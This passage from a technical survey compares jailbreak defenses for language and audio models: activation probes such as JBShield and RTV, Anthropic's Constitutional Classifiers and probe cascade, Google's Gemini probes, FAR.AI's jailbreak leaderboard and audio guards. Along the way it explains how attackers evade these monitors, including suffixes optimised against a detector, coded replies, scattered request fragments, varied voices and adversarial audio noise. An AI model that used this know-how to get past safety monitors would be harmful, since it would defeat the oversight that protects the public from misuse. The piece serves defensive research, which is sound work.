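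This comparison is fair only if the probe reads the protected model. A company that used Llama 3.3 70B only to screen prompts for another model would have to run a 70-billion-parameter model on every request, while DuoGuard has about one billion parameters.

OMNIGUARD also requires access to activations, which Verma and colleagues list as a limitation. A closed model's developer can use it on that model, but outside customers can't. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it there. The shop with the detective novel could put a probe on its own copy of Molmo and train it to recognize questions about the murderer. If the shop uses a hosted model, it has to screen photographs with a separate model, which loses most of the speed advantage.

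### JBShield: looking for two signals at once

*OMNIGUARD* doesn't test its detector against an attacker who knows how it works. Researchers have run this kind of test on JBShield, a text-only detector that also reads activations. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two directions in the protected model's activations instead of training a general classifier. The "toxic" direction points from harmless prompts toward harmful ones, and the "jailbreak" direction points from plainly worded harmful prompts toward jailbreaks.

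For a new prompt x, the detector computes

s = cos(h(x) − m, v),

where h(x) is the activation vector at the last token, m is the average vector for the comparison group and v is the direction. The comparison group is harmless prompts for the toxic score and plainly harmful prompts for the jailbreak score. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain question about the murderer should have only a high toxic score, and the model will refuse it anyway. A harmless role-play should have only a high jailbreak score. A jailbreak should have both.

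JBShield needs 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks for calibration. In tests with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, it classified 95% of prompts correctly across nine attacks and five models. When it detects a jailbreak, a second component strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal inside the model. This component lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

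JBShield couldn't always tell a harmless role-play from a jailbreak. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues replaced the harmful content in 850 jailbreak prompts with harmless content, JBShield flagged 7% of the altered prompts on Llama 3 8B and 81% on Mistral 7B.

JBShield's calibration also generously assumes that the defender knows which type of attack is coming, because it uses a separate jailbreak direction for each type. Derya and Sunar point out this implicit assumption in *Revisiting JBShield*.

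### What an attacker who knows the detector changes

An attacker who has the model's weights and the detector's settings can compute the detector's score for each candidate suffix during a search. The attacker can then favor suffixes that both get a harmful answer and keep the score low.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had reported that such attacks never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar found no detailed description or published code for that test, so they designed their own attack. In the strongest of their main settings, it produced suffixes for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 47 of these (53.4%) got past the detector and drew a harmful answer. With JBShield's second component running, the rate was 30.7%.

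The requirement for two signals was a weakness because the attacker had to defeat only one of the two checks. Every suffix in that setting still had a high jailbreak score, but none had a toxic score above the threshold, so JBShield flagged none of them. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind didn't fix this. The attack's success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

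Other probes have lost much of their accuracy against informed attackers. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a prompt-injection probe on a single layer of Qwen3-4B. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probe caught every ordinary injection but only 47.5% after the attacker optimized a suffix against it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads activations while the model writes its reply. On Llama, it caught all the attacks of two adaptive types but only 65% of those from a search that minimized the probe's score.

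OMNIGUARD also reads one layer, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to evade. Its image version may be even easier to evade, as Jain and colleagues expected of perplexity filters for images, but these studies didn't test that.

### A replacement that checks several layers

Derya and Sunar noticed that the suffixes that defeated JBShield left unusual traces at other layers, and used this to build a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses. It does this at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers.

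RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the average list for a group of known prompts and Σ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary together. This measures distance relative to the normal spread. RTV computes one distance to a group of harmless prompts and another to a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags the new prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold.

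Suppose RTV used one measurement instead of 15, and that harmless prompts averaged 0.3 and plainly harmful ones −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt that measures 0 would be three standard deviations from the harmless group and four from the harmful one, so its score would be 3. RTV looks for prompts like this, which resemble neither group. It lets plainly harmful prompts through and relies on the model to refuse them.

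The table compares the two detectors on Llama 3 8B. In the first three rows, JBShield's figures come from its original paper and are accuracies on jailbreaks and harmless prompts together. RTV's figures in those rows are the share of attacks caught, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts.

| Test | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG suffixes | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN prompts | 97% | 72% |
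| PAIR prompts | 77% | 58% |
| Suffixes designed to evade JBShield, share caught | About 0% | 100% |
| Success rate of an attack designed for this detector | 53.4% | 7% |

RTV did better against informed attackers, and it doesn't need examples of jailbreaks for calibration. Derya and Sunar attribute the better result to a conflict between the attacker's goals. Weakening the refusal signal, which the attacker has to do to get an answer, moves the 15 numbers away from those of a harmless prompt.

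Attacking RTV reportedly took 13 times as many search steps as attacking JBShield, on average (514.5 compared with 39.6). The JBShield average seems to leave out the 12 requests for which the search found no suffix. If each of those used the full limit of 600 steps, the average would be about 107 and the ratio about five. With a higher limit, an attacker might also succeed against RTV more than 7% of the time.

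An attacker who knows nothing about RTV can still often get past it with PAIR. RTV missed 42% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 12% of standard GCG suffixes. Flagging 5% of ordinary prompts would also be too much for most large services. With a threshold meant to flag 1%, RTV caught 81% of the suffixes designed to evade JBShield, down from 100%.

Checking more numbers doesn't guarantee robustness either. Bailey and colleagues, whose earlier work Derya and Sunar discuss, defeated detectors that applied the same distance measure to thousands of activations. Bailey's team could alter the embeddings directly, which someone typing a prompt can't do. Derya and Sunar didn't test RTV against an attacker with that access, or on any model other than Llama 3 8B.

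A defender can combine a probe with a detector that doesn't read activations. In the prompt injection study, the suffix that halved the probe's detection rate lowered a separate text classifier's rate only from 62.5% to 60%. However, the attacker hadn't optimized the suffix against both detectors, and one who knew about the classifier might do so.

Another option is to keep part of the detector secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes an activation monitor that depends on a secret key. An attacker who knows the method but not the key has to build a substitute monitor with a different key, optimize prompts against it, and hope they also evade the real one. The approach suits hosted models, where the developer can hide both the activations and the key, as Anthropic can with the probes it runs on Claude. If the developer releases the weights and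 the monitor together, the attacker also gets the key.

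## Constitutional Classifiers: from separate filters to activation probes in a hosted model

Anthropic runs its Claude models on its own servers, so it can read activations that customers and attackers cannot. Its first classifier defense, from January 2025, used only separate models that read text, much like Llama Guard. The second version, from January 2026, adds a probe on Claude's activations and takes far less compute to run.

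### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that Anthropic built from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The example constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

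1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Anthropic varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary requests and replies, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.
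5. It then trains one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

Anthropic can cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers. After every token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. Neither classifier needs anything from Claude except text.

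Sharma and colleagues tested two builds. For the first, 405 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this build refused far too many harmless requests.

The second build covered chemical weapons and was practical to deploy. In an automated test, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of human testing don't apply to this build, which is the one with the acceptable refusal rate.

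One submission in the human test looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a software fault. The service had kept sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. The defense therefore also depends on the surrounding software stopping a flagged reply in time.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the two-classifier system and found two weaknesses. Attackers could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by scattering it in fragments through a long harmless text. They could also have the model reply in a code that made no sense without the prompt. For example, if the reader of the detective novel asks the model to call each character by the name of a flower, the answer "It was the rose" looks harmless to a classifier that reads only replies.

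These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This loss of capability provides some protection, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce capability less. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites later research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

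Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the reply alongside it as Claude writes. Its input therefore includes both the flower names and the instruction that introduced them. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier for this without special training. The new arrangement used 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model had to read the replies.

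To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the larger one, which makes the decision. The smaller classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm there only adds some computation. In their tests, about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

### A linear probe on Claude's activations

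The production system replaces the small first-stage classifier with a probe. At each token t, the basic probe computes

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of Claude's activations at that token, W holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. OMNIGUARD chooses one layer to read, but this probe joins the activations of all layers into one long list. In Anthropic's tests, using fewer layers let more attacks through.

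A single odd token can produce a very high score. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores over a window of M = 16 tokens,

z_t = (1/M) · Σ (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), summed from k = 0 to k = M − 1.

Suppose someone asks about the plot of a detective novel, and the word "poison" scores 6 while the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. By itself, a score of 6 corresponds to a probability above 99%. The average over the 16-token window is (6 − 60) / 16, or about −3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%. A passage that explains how to make a poison should score high for many tokens in a row, which keeps its average high. The running system uses a moving average that favors recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

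A second difficulty in training is that each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it. Suppose two replies begin with the same description of the manor, then one names the gardener as the murderer and the other describes the library. Only the first is labeled "harmful". If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward 50% on the shared opening, which is harmless in both.

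Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ), summed over all positions s,

with τ = 1. If a reply had just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would get 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, as long as it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply also gets a large weight, and so a large penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and the two together reduced it most.

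Like OMNIGUARD, the probe adds little compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 2 · 46 · 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

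On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. That was fewer than the small first-stage classifier missed and slightly more than the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two separate classifiers.

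Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the larger separate classifier's scores than the smaller separate classifier's scores did. This is likely because a separate classifier has to interpret the text from scratch, while the probe reads what Claude has already computed. If Claude can process a code well enough to answer in it, its activations may reflect the real subject even when the classifier can't decode the text.

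In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives a coded reply a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. The classifier alone would have rated the reply as probably harmless, but the combined score leans toward harmful.

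The probe also explains most of the last reduction in compute. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small classifier used about a third of a unit and read every exchange, while the larger one read 10% of them, for an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, for an average of about 0.055 units. This is an eightfold reduction, the same as the paper reports.

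### Testing the four systems

The table compares the systems in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The compute figures are relative to the rebuilt 2025 system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
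|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute for the last system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of the reduction comes from newer classifier models and more efficient software, which alone cut the compute for the second stage of the cascade to a third.

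Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the 2025 paper, and the same design refused only 0.073% of requests when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. For a service with a million requests a day, 0.38%, 0.073% and 0.05% mean 3,800, 730 and 500 refusals. The production system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

The vulnerability rates are based on very few cases. If the production system had been no better than the old one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in which Claude model the system protected, and before testing the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably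 made the later tests harder to withstand, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

Over an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found an attack that made the production system answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. None had found one for the cascade either. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts, working separately from the reward program, found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a subject) for the cascade. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in a reward program can therefore miss attacks that more determined people find, and the 1,736 hours on the production system came from the same kind of program.

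### Google's probes for Gemini and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind developed a similar design at about the same time. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt. Google has since put probes informed by this work into production.

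They warn mainly about distribution shift, where the inputs a detector receives in use differ from its training examples. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives error rates in percent, and the last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate guard model.

| Test | Linear probe, average of all tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard |
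|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

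The linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages over the whole prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 90 tokens contributes 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it also failed when the prompt had so many tokens.

Using the highest token score instead of the average finds the harmful request, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

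Anthropic's probe reads all layers and uses smoothing in training, so these results don't measure how well it works. But Anthropic cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when it analyzed its probe, which leaves out the very long prompts on which Google's simpler probes failed.

The results also support combining a probe with a language model. The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues therefore set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system uses the probe's classification if the score is very low or very high, and sends anything in between to Flash. Flash classified about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

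Kramár and colleagues use an overall error measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This makes sense for a service with few attackers, but a method can score well overall and still miss many attacks. They say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Who can use the activations

Customers benefit from Anthropic's white-box access to Claude, but they can't use it to enforce their own rules. If the shop built its assistant on Claude, it would still need its own guard model to catch questions about the murderer, because Anthropic's classifiers detect content about weapons, not spoilers.

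Attackers can't calculate the probe's score for a candidate prompt the way Derya and Sunar calculated JBShield's. But each time the service cuts off a reply, they learn something and can change the prompt and try again. Hiding the score gives a hosted model an advantage over an open-weight one, but only if the developer uses its access to build such a defense.

Secrecy also makes a defense harder for outsiders to assess. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards work or compare them. Outside testers usually have to send attacks to the finished product and see which ones succeed.

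### FAR.AI's comparison of hosted models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, tested jailbreaks on flagship models from four companies. It collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. It then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, along with cyberattacks. FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If the combination succeeded on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject.

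| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The lower bound for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). For cyberattacks alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices.

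Finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or one combination in 333. The automatic judge also missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a sample that people had checked. If that rate held throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored only about 69%, below the threshold. FAR.AI says that these errors don't affect the ranking, which seems right given how large the gap is.

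A more important limit is that FAR.AI used only static attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. It left out automated searches against the live model, which it notes can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. Xander Davies, whose team tests models with their developers, reported in an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that this work had found universal jailbreaks of the same general kind for every frontier model tested, though it had become much harder.

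The ranking can also change when attackers adapt to the model over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a test of 15 hosted models from five companies. Attacks on Claude models succeeded a few percent of the time with a single message and 11% to 16% of the time over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was relatively vulnerable to single-message attacks but had the lowest rate over a conversation, about 8%.

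FAR.AI attributes the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, including Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic. The comparison is consistent with that explanation, but it can't separate the effects of probes, text classifiers and the model's own refusals. The Gemini 3.1 Pro result also isn't a test of Google's probes, because outsiders who can only send prompts can't tell which safeguards were running. FAR.AI recommends activation monitors as one layer among several.

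Newer models have appeared since. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure and that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

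### No published results for images or audio

Cunningham and colleagues report no tests of their classifiers or probe on images or audio. Sharma and colleagues describe training data made up of text, and Kramár and colleagues tested with text prompts. None of the three papers gives a detection rate for harmful requests in images or audio, or a false alarm rate for harmless ones.

One of FAR.AI's techniques is to turn a written request into an image of the text. Its main results combine these attacks with text-only ones, so they don't show how well each company's safeguards handle images. The two models that held up did so against a set of attacks that included these images, which is mildly encouraging. But an image of typed words is the simplest case, so this result is little evidence of how the models would handle altered pixels or harm that depends on a photograph and a question together.

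As with circuit breakers, some protection may carry over from text to images, because the probe keeps monitoring activations while Claude writes its reply, which is text even when the prompt is an image.

The cascade adds a risk because the larger classifier reads only what the probe passes on. If the probe gives low scores to harmful exchanges that involve pictures, the larger classifier never receives them. Google's probes failed on long text prompts, so good results on typed requests don't establish that a probe works on photographs. Anthropic or Google could test this by sending the same requests as typed text, photographs and recordings, along with harmless examples of each, and comparing how many the probe flags.

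## Speech input: defenses made for text and defenses made for audio

The published tests of Claude's and Gemini's classifiers don't cover speech, so most of the evidence on spoken jailbreaks comes from open-weight audio-language models. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two simple defenses on ten of these models, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral.

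### Two black-box defenses on ten models

Feng and colleagues used a speech synthesizer to record 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a text benchmark, and gave the models only the recordings. One defense was VoiceShield, a guard model that screens each recording before the audio-language model receives it. The other was a defensive system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer adds to every conversation. Neither requires access to the protected model's internals, so a customer of a hosted voice model could use either.

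Three of the attacks changed the words. They told the model to ignore its rules, put the request inside a role-play, or surrounded it with unrelated harmless tasks. The other two made 20 versions of each recording and counted as successful if any version worked. One varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The other edited the finished recording, for example by adding echo or changing the pitch.

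The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The last row gives the benign refusal rate.

| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (request read out plainly) | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Orders to ignore the rules | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Surrounding harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
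| 20 edits of the recording | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The averages include the row without an attack. Over the five attacks alone, they are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

The defensive prompt stopped more attacks than VoiceShield overall, but it made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. All ten models answered 23 of the 200 plainly read requests without a defense, and only two with the defensive prompt.

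VoiceShield stopped nearly all the attacks that ordered the model to ignore its rules, but it made almost no difference when the attacker tried different voices and languages.

### Why VoiceShield misses other ways of speaking

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes VoiceShield, which labels a recording safe or malicious using the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors. VoiceShield averages these into a single vector and passes it to a small classifier. This takes about a tenth of a second on a mid-range GPU.

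Emvo, the company behind it, trained the classifier on English clips that voice actors recorded in a studio. The malicious clips were attacks on a voice assistant, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or reveal a password. The safe clips were everyday requests, such as setting a timer or telling a joke. A classifier trained on these clips should recognize an order to ignore the rules, but it is less likely to recognize a plainly worded request for help with a crime, because that request doesn't attack the assistant. This fits the small drop from 7.1% to 4.4% on plain requests.

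The attack with 20 voices and languages used the same plain requests. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages. Ranjan and colleagues warn that VoiceShield won't work reliably in other languages, and they have no record of which accents their training clips cover. Translation may therefore have contributed as much to the attack's success as accent or emotion did.

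Trying 20 versions also helps the attacker. If each version had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 46% of the time, close to the rate without a defense. A guard that blocked half of the successful versions at random would lower this to about 26%. A guard that blocked only about one in 20 would lower it to 44.1%, the rate with VoiceShield. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that repetition alone doesn't explain VoiceShield's poor result.

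Surrounding a request with harmless tasks may have worked so well because averaging over the whole recording dilutes the harmful part, as in the long prompts that defeated Google's simpler probes. But length can't be the whole explanation. VoiceShield caught almost all the recordings that ordered the model to ignore its rules, and those averaged about 23 seconds, compared with 26 for recordings that added harmless tasks.

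In Emvo's own test, VoiceShield missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and flagged only 1 of 647 safe ones. These clips came from the same collection of studio recordings as the training examples. Feng and colleagues found many more false alarms, and their results show that VoiceShield was not very good at telling harmful plainly read requests from harmless ones. Benign refusals rose from 17.1% to 30.7%, so VoiceShield must have flagged at least 14 of the 100 harmless requests. Their timing data imply that it blocked about 40 of the 200 plainly read requests in total, so at most about 26 of those were harmful.

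Preparing and testing 20 voices also took longer than a role-play, about 75 seconds per request compared with 12. The role-play succeeded 37.6% of the time without a defense. An attacker in a hurry might prefer it, and VoiceShield is more useful against role-play.

These results may not apply to commercial voice assistants, which Feng and colleagues did not test. They also used synthetic recordings, so the results don't show how the defenses handle real microphones, background noise or natural accents.

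### Transcribing speech and filtering the text

A defender can also transcribe the recording with a speech recognizer and run a text guard, such as Llama Guard, on the transcript. This requires only the recording, so it works with any hosted voice model. It also lets the defender check speech with services that don't classify audio, such as OpenAI's moderation service.

If the transcript passes the filter, the developer can send the model either the transcript or the original recording. Sending only the transcript to a text model is like ECSO's use of text descriptions in place of images, so the model's text safety training applies in full. Sending the recording preserves the speaker's tone but also gives the model information that the filter didn't check.

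Suppose the reader of the detective novel says "The gardener did it" with a rising tone. The transcript may look like a statement, but the voice model recognizes a question and answers "Yes". The reader could also play a clip from the audiobook in which the murderer speaks in disguise, and ask which character has that voice. The transcript contains the words but not the voice that identifies the murderer.

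Ranjan and colleagues, who are arguing for their own guard, list three drawbacks of transcription.

- Delay: Whisper-small takes 180 to 220 milliseconds to transcribe a recording and a text moderator adds 50 to 100, for a total of up to about a third of a second.
- Lost sound: a transcript leaves out whispering, stress in the voice and signs that the speech is synthetic.
- Errors: recognizers typically get 8% to 12% of words wrong in noisy speech, and the text filter can't correct a mistake such as "transfer 100" for "transfer 1000".

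A delay of a third of a second is noticeable in live conversation, though the models in the ten-model comparison took about two seconds to refuse a request and five to answer one. A service could hide most of the delay by generating the reply while the filter runs, as DoubtProbe does for text.

Transcription should help against some of the attacks that VoiceShield missed. A young voice and an elderly one produce the same transcript if the recognizer understands both, and a text guard that covers many languages could check the translated attacks. Transcription should help less against role-play, which also works in writing. Feng and colleagues did not test a text guard on transcripts, so their comparison does not show whether this older approach would have beaten VoiceShield.

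An attacker can also target the recognizer. Ranjan and colleagues note that some noise patterns make recognizers transcribe words that nobody said. The filter fails if the transcript looks harmless but the voice model still picks up the real request from the audio. This risk doesn't arise if the developer sends the model only the transcript, because the filter and the model then receive the same text.

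### How much text safety carries over to speech

A model that processes sound directly may behave almost as safely with speech as with text if spoken and typed versions of a request produce similar activations. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a bound on how much the model's safety can differ between the two.

Take a set of requests in both typed and spoken form. Let P_text be the distribution of the model's activations in its middle to late layers for the typed versions, and P_audio the distribution for the spoken ones. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them satisfies

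D(P_audio ‖ P_text) ≤ d,

then

|Pr(unsafe reply to speech) − Pr(unsafe reply to text)| ≤ √(d/2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have a divergence of at most d, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(d/2). The remaining layers process a given set of activations the same way whether it came from speech or text, so the probability of an unsafe reply also differs by at most √(d/2) between the two.

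If typed requests get an unsafe reply with probability at most e, then spoken ones get one with probability at most

e + √(d/2).

With e = 0.02 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 + √0.01 = 0.12. A model that gives unsafe replies to 2% of typed requests could therefore give them to as many as 12% of spoken ones. The table shows how the limit changes with d when e stays at 0.02.

| Divergence d | √(d/2) | Highest possible unsafe rate for speech |
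|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.00 | No limit |

The bound gives little reassurance unless the activations match very closely. It also implies that aligning speech more closely with text carries over the weaknesses of a model's text safety along with its strengths. For example, if a typed jailbreak works 90% of the time and d is 0.02, the spoken version must work at least 80% of the time.

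The bound applies to averages over a set of requests, so the model can still respond very differently to one spoken request than to its typed version. The bound also relies on the assumption that the model's reply depends on the input only through the activations being compared.

An attacker who alters the sound can break the premise that the spoken and typed activations are close. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested 246 harmful questions on Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, two open models from 2024. The language models inside these systems answered none of the questions when the questions were typed. The full systems answered none when a synthesizer read them aloud, even with random noise added. The researchers then used each model's gradients to find noise that changed the recording only slightly but would make the model comply. With this noise, Qwen2-Audio answered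 79.5% of the questions and LLaMA-Omni answered 91.7%.

The bound also gives a minimum for d, which measures how far the noise moved the activations. If the unsafe rates for text and attacked speech differ by 0.795, then d must be at least 2 · 0.795² ≈ 1.26. For LLaMA-Omni, d must be at least 1.68. A developer could measure a tiny divergence on clean recordings and learn nothing about these attacks, because the attacker chooses noise that changes the activations without changing the words.

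### Three defenses that use the model's internals

Luo, Zhou and colleagues found in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) that audio defenses lag well behind attacks. Three of the defenses designed for audio act at different points in the model. *SPIRIT* repairs activations that noise has changed. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) pushes the model's activations toward refusal. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed pattern to the sound before it reaches the encoder.

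| Defense | Access needed to build it | Access needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT | Activations, and gradients to create example attacks | Reading and replacing activations |
| SARSteer | Activations | Adding to activations |
| ALMGuard | Gradients | Changing the input to the audio encoder |

None of the three changes the model's weights. A company that hosts its own model could run them all, but an outside customer who can only upload recordings could not run any of them in this form.

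### SPIRIT: undoing the effect of noise

Djanibekov and colleagues suspected that adversarial noise works mainly through certain neurons that are very sensitive to it. To find them, they gave the model a clean recording and an attacked version of it, and computed for each neuron

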